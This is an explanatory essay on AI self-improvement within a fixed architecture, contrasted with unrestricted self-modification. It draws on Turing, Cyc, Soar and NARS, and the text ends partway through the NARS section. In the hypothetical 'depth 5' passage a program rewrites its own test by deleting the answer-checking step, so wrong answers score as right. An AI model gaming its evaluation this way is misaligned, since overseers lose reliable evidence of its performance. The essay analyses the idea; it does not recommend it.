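# Learning to learn and to think better within a fixed architecture, as distinct from unrestricted self-modification

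## What changes, and what stays fixed, when a system improves itself?

In artificial intelligence, self-improvement means that a system helps produce a better version of itself or of its own work. The ambition is about as old as the field. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) begins its history with Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to write a program resembling a child's mind and then educate it. Turing pictured the child's brain as a notebook with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so education would fill the sheets and leave the mechanism unchanged. In the mid-1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine that outdid people at every intellectual task would also outdo them at designing machines. It would therefore design a better machine, with a new mechanism, and an "intelligence explosion" would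 follow.

The mechanism is usually called the system's architecture. It consists of the parts that the designers fix and the system's own learning does not change, such as its memory structures, basic operations and learning rule. People trying to build a mind have to decide how a mind works before they can decide which parts to fix. Here, "theory of mind" means only that account of how a mind works, which the designers build into the system as its architecture. Psychologists use the same phrase for the ability to attribute beliefs and wishes to other people.

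In *Thoughts on Architecture*, Rosenbloom (2023) defines an architecture as a fixed framework that both enables and delimits a space of variations, which he summarizes as system = architecture + variations. In a house, the walls stay fixed while the furniture moves, and they both make furnished rooms possible and limit what fits in them. In a computer, the instruction set stays fixed while programs and data vary. In a mind, on this view, the mechanisms stay fixed while knowledge and skills vary.

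Bounded self-improvement is improvement in a system's learning or reasoning that leaves its architecture unchanged. "Bounded" describes what may change, not how capable the system can become. Unrestricted self-modification, at the other extreme, lets a system rewrite any part of itself, including the part that makes and judges the rewrites. Machine-learning engineers often use "architecture" to mean only the layout of a neural network, but here it also includes the network's learning rule. It does not include the weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

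### An algebra program at five depths

Suppose a team writes a program to solve school algebra. They give it a few basic moves (add the same quantity to both sides, multiply out brackets, take roots), a store for identities, a search procedure that tries one move after another, and a learning routine that turns solved exercises into stored identities. They let it choose its practice exercises and how long to spend on each attempt, and they reserve memory for recording how those choices turned out. Their test consists of two hundred exercises that the program never practises on. A checker substitutes each answer back into its equation, and a change to the program is kept only if the score does not drop.

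Self-improvement needs an evaluation criterion, a test or score used to decide whether to keep a change, because "better" has no meaning until someone chooses how to measure it. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, includes the evaluator in its definition of self-improvement.

At depth 1 the program learns a new algebraic identity. After enough exercises like x² − 9 = 0, it stores a² − b² = (a − b)(a + b), and it can then factor x⁴ − 16 in two steps, into (x − 2)(x + 2)(x² + 4). The program has gained knowledge, but it will learn the next identity exactly as it learned this one, so this is plain learning.

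Depth 2 concerns practice. The program checks its record and finds that it learned nothing from exercises it could already solve, or from exercises so hard that it never reached a solution to learn from. So it practises on the ones in between. Its learning routine has not changed, but it now reaches new identities sooner. Researchers call this learning to learn, or meta-learning, which means using experience of many tasks to learn new ones faster or better. They usually describe it as two nested loops. The inner loop learns one task, and the outer loop adjusts how the inner loop learns, in this case by choosing its exercises.

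At depth 3 the program learns when to abandon an approach. This is a form of metareasoning, which is reasoning about which thoughts are worth having and when to stop thinking. For example, the program may try to solve (x + 1)⁸ = 256 by multiplying out the bracket, which produces nine terms and no obvious next step. Taking the eighth root of both sides quickly gives the real solutions, 1 and −3. The program learns from its record that continuing rarely helps once an expression has doubled in length and no factor is apparent, so it starts giving up at that point.

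*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates systems that get better results by changing their internal state from systems that get them by spending more computation. An algebra program given an extra minute per exercise will score higher, but it loses the gain when the extra minute is taken away. Extra thinking time alone is therefore not depth 3, though the two are easy to confuse. The survey also describes an overlap, in which a system learns when to reason for longer, and this is the modern relative of depth 3.

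Depth 4 differs in kind from the others because the program changes the learning routine itself. The original routine stores every shortcut it finds, and after ten thousand exercises the near-duplicates slow the search. The program rewrites the routine's source code so that it replaces particular numbers with letters before storing a shortcut. The team's test is still in place, so a bad rewrite will lower the score and the old code will return.

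At depth 5 the program rewrites the test. It might add cubic equations, which would make the test harder and perhaps better. It might also delete the step that substitutes answers back into the equation. Wrong answers would then score as high as right ones, and every later rewrite would be judged by that faulty test. A high score on the new test is therefore no evidence that the test has improved.

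Depths 2 and 3 are the interesting kind of bounded self-improvement, because the program gets better at learning and thinking while its design stays fixed. Depths 4 and 5 are self-modification. A program that could freely make changes at both of these depths, with nothing else off limits, would be capable of unrestricted self-modification.

Awkwardly, depth 2 counts as bounded only because the team left the choice of exercises open. If the team had hard-coded "practise in textbook order", the program could have reached the same behaviour only by editing its code, and the same gain would have counted as depth 4. An observer watching the program practise cannot tell which was the case. Ben Goertzel, a researcher in artificial general intelligence, makes a related complaint when he calls the line between self-programming and learning "slippery" in *Self-Programming = Learning about* (2011).

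### Rules, mechanisms and criteria

Koch (2026) offers a more systematic vocabulary in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, distinguishing three kinds of object inside a system. Functional rules govern what the system does; modification mechanisms change the rules; and evaluation criteria select or judge the changes. In neural network training, the weights act as rules, the optimiser that adjusts them is a mechanism, and the loss function that scores the errors is a criterion. In the algebra program, the stored identities are the rules, the learning routine is the mechanism, and the test is the criterion.

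Stripped of its subscripts, Koch's formula for a single change is

R(t+1) = M(R(t), N, W)

The mechanism M takes the current rule R(t), the criterion N and the state of the outside world W, and returns the next version of the rule. Systems fall into four regimes, according to the deepest thing they change.

| Depth | What the algebra program changes | Koch's regime | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
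| none | Nothing: it solves an exercise and keeps no trace | 1, fixed | Action only |
| 1 | A stored identity | 2, local | Plain learning |
| 2 | Its choice of exercises | 3, structural | Bounded self-improvement |
| 3 | Its rule for giving up | 3, structural | Bounded self-improvement |
| 4 | Its learning code | 3, structural | Self-modification |
| 5 | The test | 4, evaluative | Self-modification |

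Depths 2, 3 and 4 all fall within Koch's structural regime, Regime 3, which covers both control rules and the mechanisms that modify rules. Regime 3 therefore includes both bounded and unrestricted self-improvement. Koch classifies changes by the function of the changed part, while the bounded/unrestricted distinction depends on whether the designers left that part open to change. Both classifications are reasonable, but a claim that a system "modifies how it learns" describes only the part's function, not whether the designers left it open.

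Koch offers an experimental way to tell Regime 2 from Regime 3, which is to change the task, for example by moving the algebra program on to trigonometry. If the program has only picked up algebraic identities, it will learn the new subject the same way as before. If it has changed how it learns, its learning curve should look different across several new subjects. This transfer test would detect depth 2 but would not distinguish it from depth 4.

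Regime 4 has its own difficulty, because any definite verdict on a change needs a criterion that stays fixed while the change is judged. Koch calls this condition local evaluative closure. Suppose the algebra program proposes to replace its test with a new one. If it uses the old test to approve the replacement, the old test still governs in that respect. If it uses a third test, somebody has to explain where that test came from and how it relates to the first. The program could try the new test on an isolated copy of itself, but it would still be judging the copy by some standard it already had. Koch finds no uncontroversial example of Regime 4 in present-day AI. When developers train a model on human feedback or reshape its reward, either they govern the change themselves or a higher criterion stays fixed.

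The word "bounded" is also ambiguous, because Chen and colleagues define it differently. In their usage, bounded self-refinement improves a system against a fixed, external evaluator, and open-ended self-improvement begins when the system can also change the criteria or machinery of improvement. They would therefore class an agent that rewrites its own working code as bounded, as long as it is evaluated externally and the machinery that selects the rewrites stays fixed. Under the definition used here, that agent is not bounded, because part of its architecture has changed. Neither usage is wrong, but the same system may be described as bounded under one and self-modifying under the other.

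### Three levels of self-programming

An older classification comes from research on artificial general intelligence, which aims to build systems that can handle a wide range of tasks. *Approaches and Assumptions of Self-Programming in Achieving Artificial General Intelligence* (Thórisson, Nivel and colleagues, 2012) defines self-programming as a system producing its own programs. Under this definition, the designers supply the principles for creating programs, and the system works out the details from experience while it runs. The paper starts from a finite set of primitive actions, A, and distinguishes three levels of self-programming.

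A level-one system composes programs from the actions in A. The algebra program does this if it strings together "multiply out, collect terms, take the square root" and saves the sequence for reuse. A level-two system can also create new primitives. If the algebra program's original moves cannot rename part of an expression, acquiring the move "let u = x²" lets it turn x⁴ − 5x² + 4 = 0 into an ordinary quadratic, which no sequence of the old moves could quite do. A level-three system can also change the principles by which it composes programs and creates primitives, up to replacing some or all of the programs its designers gave it. Depth 4 belongs here, and so does depth 5 if the test is one of those programs.

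Depths 2 and 3 fit less neatly. Thórisson and colleagues do not count adjusting parameters alone as self-programming, so a program that only tunes the number that determines when it gives up is learning without programming itself. If it wrote itself a new practice routine out of existing actions, it would be at level one. Whether something counts as a primitive also depends on which level of the computer one considers, because a program at one level can serve as a single action at the level above. The three levels therefore describe what a system builds with, but they do not distinguish changes to the learning code from changes to the test, which Koch takes most care to separate.

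Thórisson and colleagues note that some program has to control the creation of new primitives, and some program has to control changes to the principles. Designers can add further levels of control, but there is always a last program that nothing in the system revises. More levels make the system more flexible, but also less stable and harder to analyse.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran into the same regress while building the system described in *Hyperagents*. If a fixed component makes the improvements, its design limits what the system can become, and adding a second component to improve the first only moves the limit to the second. They therefore combined the part that solves tasks and the part that makes improvements into one program that can edit all of its own code. Even so, in their main experiments the program could not change the underlying language model, the evaluation procedure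 or the rule for choosing which version to modify next.

### Where the fixed part lies in a language-model agent

Most current systems are built around a large language model, and their parts are less neatly labelled than the algebra program's. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, write such an agent as a pair, A = (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's weights and Σ is the scaffold, the program around the model that supplies prompts, tools, memory and control flow. A change to either can improve the agent, but they count it as self-improvement only if the agent's own activity produces the signal for the change and the change lasts.

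That requirement excludes most in-context learning, in which a trained model adapts to a task using the text or history in its input, with no change to its weights. For example, a model shown three worked factorisations will often manage a fourth, but it loses the benefit when a new conversation starts. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) has a similar category, local improvement, for revisions within an episode that the system does not retain.

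The weights are harder to classify, because they change during training but usually stay frozen in a deployed agent, where they are effectively part of the architecture from the agent's perspective. As *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning* (2021) puts it, "one level's innateness is another level's learning". Even with frozen weights, an agent's way of learning may still change. *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning* (2022) argues that a network that updates only its memory can represent the same functions as one that rewrites its own weights, provided both have rich enough parameters.

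Koch insists on stating where the system's boundary lies. A model that a company's training pipeline adjusts from outside does not modify itself, though the model and pipeline together might. Enlarging the boundary changes which system is under discussion without giving the original model any new power. The term "architecture" likewise means little until one specifies which system it refers to and over what period.

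### Changing, compounding and running away

A system can change itself without improving. Yampolskiy gives the example of a computer virus that rewrites its own code to escape detection. Each copy looks different, but the algorithm stays the same, and the virus gets no better at anything.

Self-improvement is recursive when a retained change makes the system better at producing the next change. Steady improvement can happen without this. The algebra program could adjust its time limit a thousand times, and gain a little each time, without becoming any better at adjusting it. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026) makes the point about the field as a whole that repeated optimisation alone does not establish recursive improvement.

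Recursion does not require self-modification either. Depth 2 already meets the definition in a modest way, since a better choice of exercises leads to the next identities sooner while the architecture stays fixed. Recursion can also involve more than one system. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes recursive improvement spread across AI agents, human researchers, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure, with each cycle adding to the capacity for the next. Laboratories now often use "recursive self-improvement" in roughly this sense. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, full recursive self-improvement means AI systems that build their own successors, so the "self" is a line of models, and none of them needs to change its own code.

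Runaway improvement is recursive self-improvement with a stronger requirement, that the gains grow from round to round. Yampolskiy gives the counterexample of a program that makes other programs run faster and is applied to its own source code. As an illustration, the first pass might make it 20% more efficient and the second 3%, for a combined gain of about 24%. This is recursive in a sense, because each pass produces a faster optimiser to carry out the next, but after a few more passes there is nothing left to gain.

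Yampolskiy would not call that recursive, because he reserves the word for systems that escape diminishing returns. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, adopt his division into weak and strong forms. The strong form improves the capacity to improve, which starts a potentially unbounded feedback loop, and they judge that no deployed system has convincingly achieved it. Including the escape from diminishing returns in the definition hides what may well be the common case, a system that gets better at improving itself but still levels off. Wen distinguishes getting better at self-improvement from accelerating improvement, and concludes that existing systems can in limited settings improve how they produce later updates, but that nobody has yet established reliably accelerating improvement.

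Whether gains grow or shrink depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. Answering this takes growth models and measurement, because knowing which part of a system is frozen is not enough. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues that an agent with frozen weights and an editable scaffold may keep enlarging the set of changes it can reach.

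## Why not hand-code every capability?

The most direct way to give a machine a skill is to program it in. Programmers do this all the time, often with better results than any learning method would give, as with arithmetic in a pocket calculator. But advocates of bounded self-improvement start from the claim that nobody could build a generally competent system this way.

1. General competence takes more skills than people can write by hand.
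2. The world goes on changing after the designers have finished.
3. So the system must acquire skills itself.
4. A fixed, narrow learning method fails on unfamiliar kinds of task.
5. So the system must also get better at learning and reasoning.
6. None of this requires the system to rewrite its architecture, because people acquire their skills without redesigning their brains.

In their 2012 editorial on self-programming, Thórisson and colleagues argue that hand-coding is unlikely to produce human-grade general intelligence, because a system that has to adapt to a wide range of tasks must be able to change itself more deeply than ordinary software can. They add that even a slight unpredictable change in its environment is likely to make a hand-crafted system fail in unpredictable ways.

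"Unlikely" and "likely" are weaker than the "must" in the numbered version. If "must" means that no system could become generally competent in any other way, a single working counterexample would refute the argument. The argument is much easier to defend, though less interesting, if "must" means only that learning takes less work than programming or is more robust. Most of the evidence supports this weaker reading.

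### Turing's arithmetic

Turing (1950) made a rough estimate of what hand-coding would cost. His target was a machine that could play the imitation game, in which it tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation. He guessed that it would need no more than a billion binary digits of storage, about half of what he allowed for the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He reckoned that he wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people could finish the job in fifty years:

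60 workers × 50 years × 365 days × 1,000 digits ≈ 1.1 billion digits

This estimate assumes work every day of the year, and Turing added the condition that no work was thrown away. Even so, 3,000 person-years of labour is possible, since a company with 12,000 programmers does that much in three months. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, suspected that a billion digits was too low, but found the amount of labour fairly plausible given modern programming tools. Turing concluded only that a faster method seemed desirable, and the estimate supports little more than that.

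Turing's faster alternative was a child machine that would start mostly blank and learn from teachers. He assumed that teaching it would take about as much work as raising a human child. One full-time teacher for twenty years is 20 person-years, less than 1% of the 3,000 he estimated for hand-coding.

Turing thought rewards and punishments could be only part of this education because each one conveys very little, so he also wanted to give the machine orders in a symbolic language. Some of the most important orders would govern which rule of inference to apply next, since he thought these choices separate a brilliant reasoner from a "footling" one. One of his examples was an order not to use a slower method once another has been proved quicker. He expected the machine to produce some of these orders itself by generalising from experience, so his proposal included bounded self-improvement in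 reasoning from the start. The algebra program's rule for giving up on a hopeless expression is this kind of order.

The 1% figure doesn't include the work of finding a good child machine. Turing did not expect to find one on the first try. An experimenter would build a machine, teach it, see how well it learned, and then try a different design. He compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement replacing natural selection, and hoped it would be faster because an experimenter can trace a weakness to its cause and choose the next mutation to fix it. Nobody knows in advance how many designs will fail before one works. Hall, writing in 2007, thought that half a century of work had brought the field close to a mind with everything except the ability to learn and grow.

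Hall also argues for the child machine on the grounds that an adult mind can still learn, form concepts and draw new inferences. Anyone who programs an adult mind by hand therefore has to program those abilities too, and might as well program them first and let the machine learn the rest. This argument does not depend on counting digits, and it is a good one if general competence includes the ability to learn. It does not apply to someone who wants only a fixed list of adult skills and is willing to program each one by hand.

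### Forty years of Cyc

Cyc, which Doug Lenat and Mary Shepherd began in 1984, tried hand-coding on a large scale. It is a huge store of common sense, written by hand in a formal language, together with programs that draw conclusions from it. It contains facts too obvious for an encyclopedia, such as that you have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still peanut butter but half a table is not a table.

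Cyc is the largest test of hand-coding, though its founders did not intend hand-coding to replace learning. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, blamed the failures of earlier learning programs on ignorance. People learn something new by finding something similar they already know and noting the differences, so a system that knows almost nothing has little to compare new things with. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, later wrote that the plan was to hand-write about a million axioms and then have machine learning and the reading of ordinary text take over, starting in the mid-1990s.

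| | Labour (person-years) | Written by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's estimate, 1950 | 3,000 | about 1 billion binary digits of program |
| Cyc in 1995 | about 100 | about 1 million axioms |
| Cyc in 2023 | 2,000 | tens of millions of assertions |

The 2023 figures come from *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023). By then the project had used two-thirds of the labour in Turing's estimate, and people were still writing the knowledge in by hand. Liu's *Cyc* puts the total at 30 million rules and 200 million dollars. That count gives an average of about 15,000 rules per person-year, compared with about 10,000 in 1995. If knowledge made further knowledge much easier to acquire, the rate should have climbed steeply. It does not appear to have done so, although the comparison is crude, since one general rule can replace a million particular ones and Lenat himself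 called the exact number of assertions a red herring.

Hiring more people would not have solved this. When Cyc's managers tried larger teams, total output generally fell because the work became less coherent and reporting chains grew longer. The imaginary company with 12,000 programmers would probably not finish Turing's job in three months.

Lenat and Marcus also show why the number of facts in the world is a poor argument against hand-coding. If a system has to know that a moose is not a mouse, and likewise for every pair among the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing, writing a separate rule for each pair takes something like a hundred million rules. Cyc's team instead pointed the system to the Linnaean classification of species and wrote one rule, which assumes that two groups have no members in common unless one falls inside the other. A limited number of rules can cover an unlimited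 number of tasks, just as a short program for addition covers every possible sum. The premise that general competence takes more skills than people can write therefore has to rest on the claim that people eventually run out of convenient generalisations.

Cyc's developers ran short of fast ways for it to reason. Its language could express nearly anything a person might say, but its general-purpose theorem prover was too slow to be useful. The prover was a last resort, and the team eventually switched it off after it timed out on more than a million queries in a row. They relied instead on specialised reasoners, such as one that recognises quadratic equations and applies the quadratic formula. Cyc had 20 of these in 1989 and over 1,100 by 2023. When Cyc was too slow in a new application, the engineers showed its reasoning to human experts, asked how they avoided so many steps, and often wrote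 another reasoner based on the answer.

Cyc's reasoning did improve, but people did much of the work, one application at a time. This is better evidence for the fifth step of the argument, that learning and reasoning must themselves improve, than for the claim that there is too much to write down.

MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that the people behind Cyc considered it ready for practical use. Lenat and Marcus describe one such use, a project with the Cleveland Clinic in which Cyc looked for causal chains that could explain statistical links between mutations and diseases. They also concede that Cyc is often not broad, deep or fast enough, and they recommend combining it with language models. Liu is more critical, arguing that there is no evidence that Cyc has general intelligence and that the company's secrecy has made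 matters worse.

Cyc's outcome is strong evidence against hand-coding as a practical route to general competence. It does not show that the route is impossible, because Cyc was one project committed to one family of formal languages. The outcome is also a problem for advocates of learning, since Lenat expected learning to accelerate once the system knew enough, and on Liu's account it never reached that point.

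### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a reinforcement learning researcher, made a broader generalisation in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, summarise it as the observation that methods which scale with computing power tend to outperform methods built on domain knowledge. They agree, and expect that people will need to know less and less about proteins to build a system that predicts how proteins fold.

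The claim that general methods "tend to outperform" hand-coded knowledge supports the view that learning is useful, but doesn't show that it is necessary. The claim is also a problem for bounded self-improvement, because an architecture contains its designers' theory of how minds work, which is itself domain knowledge. If hand-written knowledge of chess or proteins loses to computation in the long run, hand-written knowledge of how to learn may lose too. Anyone who uses the bitter lesson as an argument against Cyc therefore has reason to worry about elaborate architectures as well.

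A system can combine hand-coded and learned parts. In *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*, the journalist Alex Kantrowitz records asking Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether a model with a lot of hard-coded parts could ever count as artificial general intelligence. Hassabis first said no, then said it depended on how much was hard-coded. He cited AlphaGo, the Go-playing program that combines neural networks with a hand-designed procedure for searching through possible moves.

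Goldfeder and colleagues also question whether systems should aim for general competence. They argue that evolution made people good at the tasks that mattered for survival, and that people seem general only because they cannot see what they are unable to do. A system with finite resources that tried to learn infinitely many tasks would have almost no resources for each. A specialist needs fewer skills, but hand-coding them would not remove its need to learn. Goldfeder and colleagues still regard the space of possible skills as effectively unbounded, so they propose measuring intelligence by how quickly a system acquires a new one.

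### Who has to do the learning?

Few would dispute the second premise, that the world changes after a system is designed. Thórisson and colleagues give the example of C4.5, an algorithm that builds a program for sorting cases into classes. C4.5 cannot adapt if its inputs drift outside the limits that the programmer set. Someone has to respond to such a change, but not necessarily the system itself, since programmers routinely release updates.

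*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) bases its account of advanced AI on this gap. It treats general intelligence as the ability to develop new capabilities, where developing a capability means building a system that has it. The builder need not change. Drexler describes developers who gather data from many copies of a deployed system, use a central development service to produce an improved version, test it, and deploy it. The development service can itself consist of AI systems, which other services can improve.

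In support, Drexler argues that a system can stay competent after it stops learning. If a drug stopped a brilliant scientist from forming new long-term memories, people would still recognise the scientist's intelligence. Software developers routinely separate learning from competence, since each released version can be fixed and stable.

This defeats the third step as it stands, because a deployed system can be competent and keep up with the world without acquiring any skills itself. But Drexler has not shown that learning is dispensable. He has moved it to his development services, which do a great deal of it. If "the system", in Koch's sense, includes those services, then it does acquire its own skills.

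Moving the learning elsewhere delays improvement, because between updates a fixed system has to handle every surprise with the skills it already has. The delay hardly matters for school algebra, which will be the same next year, but it matters more for an assistant in a company whose products, staff and software change every week. On the other hand, pooling the experience of thousands of copies gives the central service far more to learn from than any one copy would see. Drexler thinks this advantage is strong enough to make self-modification the wrong default picture of how systems improve.

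### Breadth with frozen weights

Large language models look like Drexler's case in practice. A pretrained model can draft a contract, find a bug and explain a proof without any change to its weights after release, which raises the question of why a system should have to keep learning.

The model acquired those skills in training, so its breadth supports the case against hand-coding. The objection does count against a narrower claim, that a broadly competent system must keep learning after its designers have finished.

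The usual reply is that a frozen model still learns in its context. It can pick up a new task from a few examples in its input, an ability it learned in training rather than one a programmer wrote. But it normally loses what it learned this way when the conversation ends, and a scaffold that saves notes for later helps only to the extent that the right notes are put back into the input.

Hassabis did not think that was enough. Speaking to Kantrowitz at Davos in early 2026, he said he wanted models to learn "out in the wild" as well as in training, and in a deeper way than by having a user's data in the context window. Ideally the model itself would change over time, but he said the technique for this "has not been cracked yet". He said AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned board games from scratch, had done this kind of learning in a narrow domain, but it remained to be seen whether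 such methods would work in the messier real world. He listed continual learning among the one or two big breakthroughs that artificial general intelligence might still need, though he did not rule out that scaling up existing methods would be enough.

Both sides can use this testimony. The head of a leading laboratory names continual learning as a missing piece, yet his laboratory's models became very broadly capable without it. It is reasonable to conclude that a system can be broadly capable without lasting learning after release, but needs either that learning or repeated retraining to stay current and to learn about a particular user or workplace.

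Hassabis goes further and calls learning "almost a defining feature" of artificial general intelligence, because by "general" he means able to learn in any domain. Learning is then necessary, but only because of how he defines "general".

### Does the learning have to get better?

Hall's history of the field supports the fourth premise, that a fixed and narrow learning method fails on unfamiliar tasks. He found that earlier systems either learned from experience, but only within an area their designers had defined in advance, or were more general but "learned" only when somebody programmed them.

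Learning to learn helps because the tasks that a system actually meets have something in common. The "no free lunch" theorem, which Goldfeder and colleagues cite against claims of true generality, implies that no single learning algorithm is best for every problem. It also applies to a program that improves how it learns, because that program is a single algorithm if one counts the outer loop as part of it. The theorem doesn't show that the tasks have anything in common, so it doesn't strengthen the case against hand-coding.

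The fourth premise, that a *narrow* fixed method fails, also doesn't establish that the method must improve, because a broad fixed method would do instead. Gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights a little at a time to reduce its errors, is the obvious candidate, since engineers use much the same rule for text, images and proteins. The frozen-model example complicates this, because a fixed training rule produced a model that could learn new tasks from its input. Better learning was a by-product of the broad fixed method in that case, though no one has shown that it had to be.

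If unforeseen tasks keep arriving, something or somebody therefore has to learn after the design is finished, but nothing more is strictly necessary. How useful it is for the deployed system to do this learning itself, and to get better at it, depends on how fast its world changes and how much outside help it gets. Thórisson and colleagues argue differently but reach a similar view. They list seven design questions for self-programming systems, such as whether the system can learn new things about its own actions and goals, and deny that these are yes-or-no matters. They think it may be inappropriate to call such features "necessary" for artificial general intelligence, and prefer to ask how far each one enables the "general" part.

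### Learning without redesigning the brain

The last step of the argument, that none of this requires rewriting the architecture, is based on the human example. People learn languages, trades, calculus and how to study without redesigning their brains. Hall adds that they do so without runaway self-improvement.

Brains change physically as people learn, so the example works only if the connections between neurons change, much as a network's weights do, while the mechanisms that adjust them stay the same. That is plausible, but whether those mechanisms stay constant from infancy to adulthood is a question for neuroscience, and the fact that nobody operates on their own brain does not settle it.

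Turing asked how learning could change a machine's rules of operation if those rules completely describe how it will react to anything. He answered that the complete rules never change, and that learning changes lesser rules that are only temporarily valid. He compared this to the United States Constitution, under which ordinary laws come and go. The comparison may extend further than he intended, since the Constitution also contains a procedure for amending itself.

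Thórisson and colleagues disagree with this last step, though they are among the best advocates of the earlier ones. They hold that a system cannot improve its own mental capacities without some form of architectural programming. To get better at acquiring knowledge, in their view, it must essentially reprogram the code its designers gave it for that purpose. They expect a successful system of this kind to contain several hundred times more code written by itself than by its designers.

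This is too strong as a general claim. The algebra program learned faster without any change to its learning code, because its designers had left the choice of exercises open. Thórisson and colleagues have a point when designers have fixed something that needs to change, because then only a change to the architecture will help. Even their self-constructing systems start from a predefined core of primitive concepts.

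The human example shows that some fixed architecture is enough for human-level learning, but not that any engineer has found one. Evolution took a very long time to produce the brain, and Turing expected his experimenter to go through several child machines. Cyc's engineers began with a simple scheme of objects and labelled slots, but found it awkward for statements about beliefs, words like "every", and statements about other statements. The engineers, rather than Cyc itself, replaced the scheme with a much richer logic. Lenat advised anyone attempting something similar not to shrink from fundamental changes when the system's future depended on them.

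## What did the builders of cognitive architectures let their systems change?

A cognitive architecture is a theory of mind written as a program. Its builders fix that program and leave the rest for the system to learn. Soar, NARS, AERA and Eurisko differ in what they fix and what they leave to learning. Eurisko is more often called a discovery program, but it belongs here because its designer tried to leave almost nothing fixed.

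### Soar learns from getting stuck

Allen Newell, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom developed Soar in the early 1980s to handle many kinds of problem with one set of mechanisms. Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, explains that every Soar agent runs on the same code, which no agent can access. The fixed parts include the memories, the decision procedure and the learning methods. The agent's knowledge can grow, and its skills take the form of if–then rules.

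The rules respond to working memory, which holds the agent's current goals, perceptions and intermediate results. Some rules propose operators, which are single steps of thought or action, and other rules compare them. A fixed decision procedure uses these comparisons to pick an operator, further rules carry it out, and the cycle starts again.

Soar reaches an impasse when no rule proposes an operator, when several operators tie, or when no rule can carry out the operator the agent has chosen. Soar then opens a substate (originally called a subgoal), in which the agent uses the same decision cycle to work out what to do. When the agent finds an answer, a mechanism called chunking compiles the reasoning into a new rule.

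A simplified version of one of Laird's examples shows how this works. A robot in a hall has to reach the kitchen. It can go into the pantry or the office, and the map in its working memory shows a door from the pantry to the kitchen.

1. The robot's rules propose "go to the pantry" and "go to the office". No rule ranks them, so they tie and Soar opens a substate.
2. In the substate, the robot imagines each move. One of its rules marks a move as promising if the new room has a door to the goal room, so the pantry gets the mark.
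3. Another rule turns the mark into a preference for the pantry. The preference applies to the original decision, so it breaks the tie.
4. Chunking now works backwards from the preference. It came from the "promising" mark, which existed only inside the substate, so chunking looks further back to see where the mark came from. It finds the proposed move, the goal and the door on the map. All three were there before the impasse, so the search stops.
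5. These three facts become the conditions of a new rule, with variables replacing the particular rooms. If the goal is to be in room X, and a proposed move leads to room Y, and Y has a door to X, then that move is best.

The next time the robot is one room away from its goal, in this building or another, it picks the right door without an impasse. This is depth 3, because the robot has learned which option to prefer, much as the algebra program learned when to give up. Other impasses produce other kinds of rules, including rules that add operators or new ways to carry out existing ones.

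Given enough time, the robot would have chosen the pantry without the new rule, because it could already work out everything the rule contains. Chunking adds outside knowledge only when the agent obtained some while it was in the substate, for example by asking a person. Laird says the latest version produces rules that are correct relative to the reasoning in the substate, so if that reasoning was wrong, the rule preserves the mistake and the agent makes it faster. Soar adds the rule to memory immediately, without a test like the algebra team's two hundred exercises.

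Learning more rules can also make a system slower, because it has to check them against working memory. Researchers call this the utility problem, and it slowed the algebra program as its near-duplicate shortcuts piled up. Laird reports that forming chunks takes very little computation and that the gains in performance are much greater, but he gives no figures for either. He also says that Soar agents with millions of items in their long-term memories have kept up with events in real time, at about 50 milliseconds per decision. This is partly because Soar's designers gave it a separate store for facts, since matching slows down considerably as working memory grows.

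That store was not in the original design. For years chunking was Soar's only way of learning. Rosenbloom, Newell and Laird concluded in *Towards the Knowledge Level in Soar* that chunking worked well enough for skills but left significant questions about how an agent could learn facts and remember events. The designers later added a memory for facts, a memory for experiences, and reinforcement learning, which adjusts the agent's numerical preferences according to reward. As with Cyc's change of logic, people had to make these changes because the system could not.

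Soar has a long record of working agents. In simulation, TacAir-Soar flew every type of tactical mission that the US Air Force and Navy fly with fixed-wing aircraft. An agent called Rosie has learned more than 60 games and puzzles from instructions in restricted English, and can generalise from being taught something once. Laird rated Soar on 15 abilities that he thinks a humanlike agent needs, and gave it a "yes" on eight, a "partial" on five and a "no" on two.

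After 40 years of work, he still felt that something essential was missing, above all an agent's ability to "bootstrap" itself from its architecture and some innate knowledge to competence across many tasks. Rosie makes little progress without close human guidance and cannot form new abstract concepts on its own. The admission is serious because he had every reason to be generous to Soar. Critics have built a general argument, the "bootstrap fallacy", on failures like Rosie's. Soar's agents became faster and learned new tasks, but they did not get much better at finding out what they needed to learn.

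### NARS keeps its logic and revises everything else

Pei Wang designed NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, around his definition of intelligence as the ability to adapt while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. According to *Self in NARS, an AGI System* (Wang, Li and Hammer, 2018), this requires the system to work with a fixed amount of computing power on problems that can arrive at any moment and may have content nobody anticipated.

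The designers fix the inference rules, the formulas for weighing evidence, the basic routine for allocating time and memory, and a few built-in operations. The system acquires its beliefs, most of its goals and its more complicated actions. It can revise even the beliefs that the programmers put in at the start, which is why it is "non-axiomatic".

Each belief in NARS carries two numbers. If w is the total amount of evidence about a statement and w⁺ is the amount in its favour, then

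frequency = w⁺ / w  confidence = w / (w + k)

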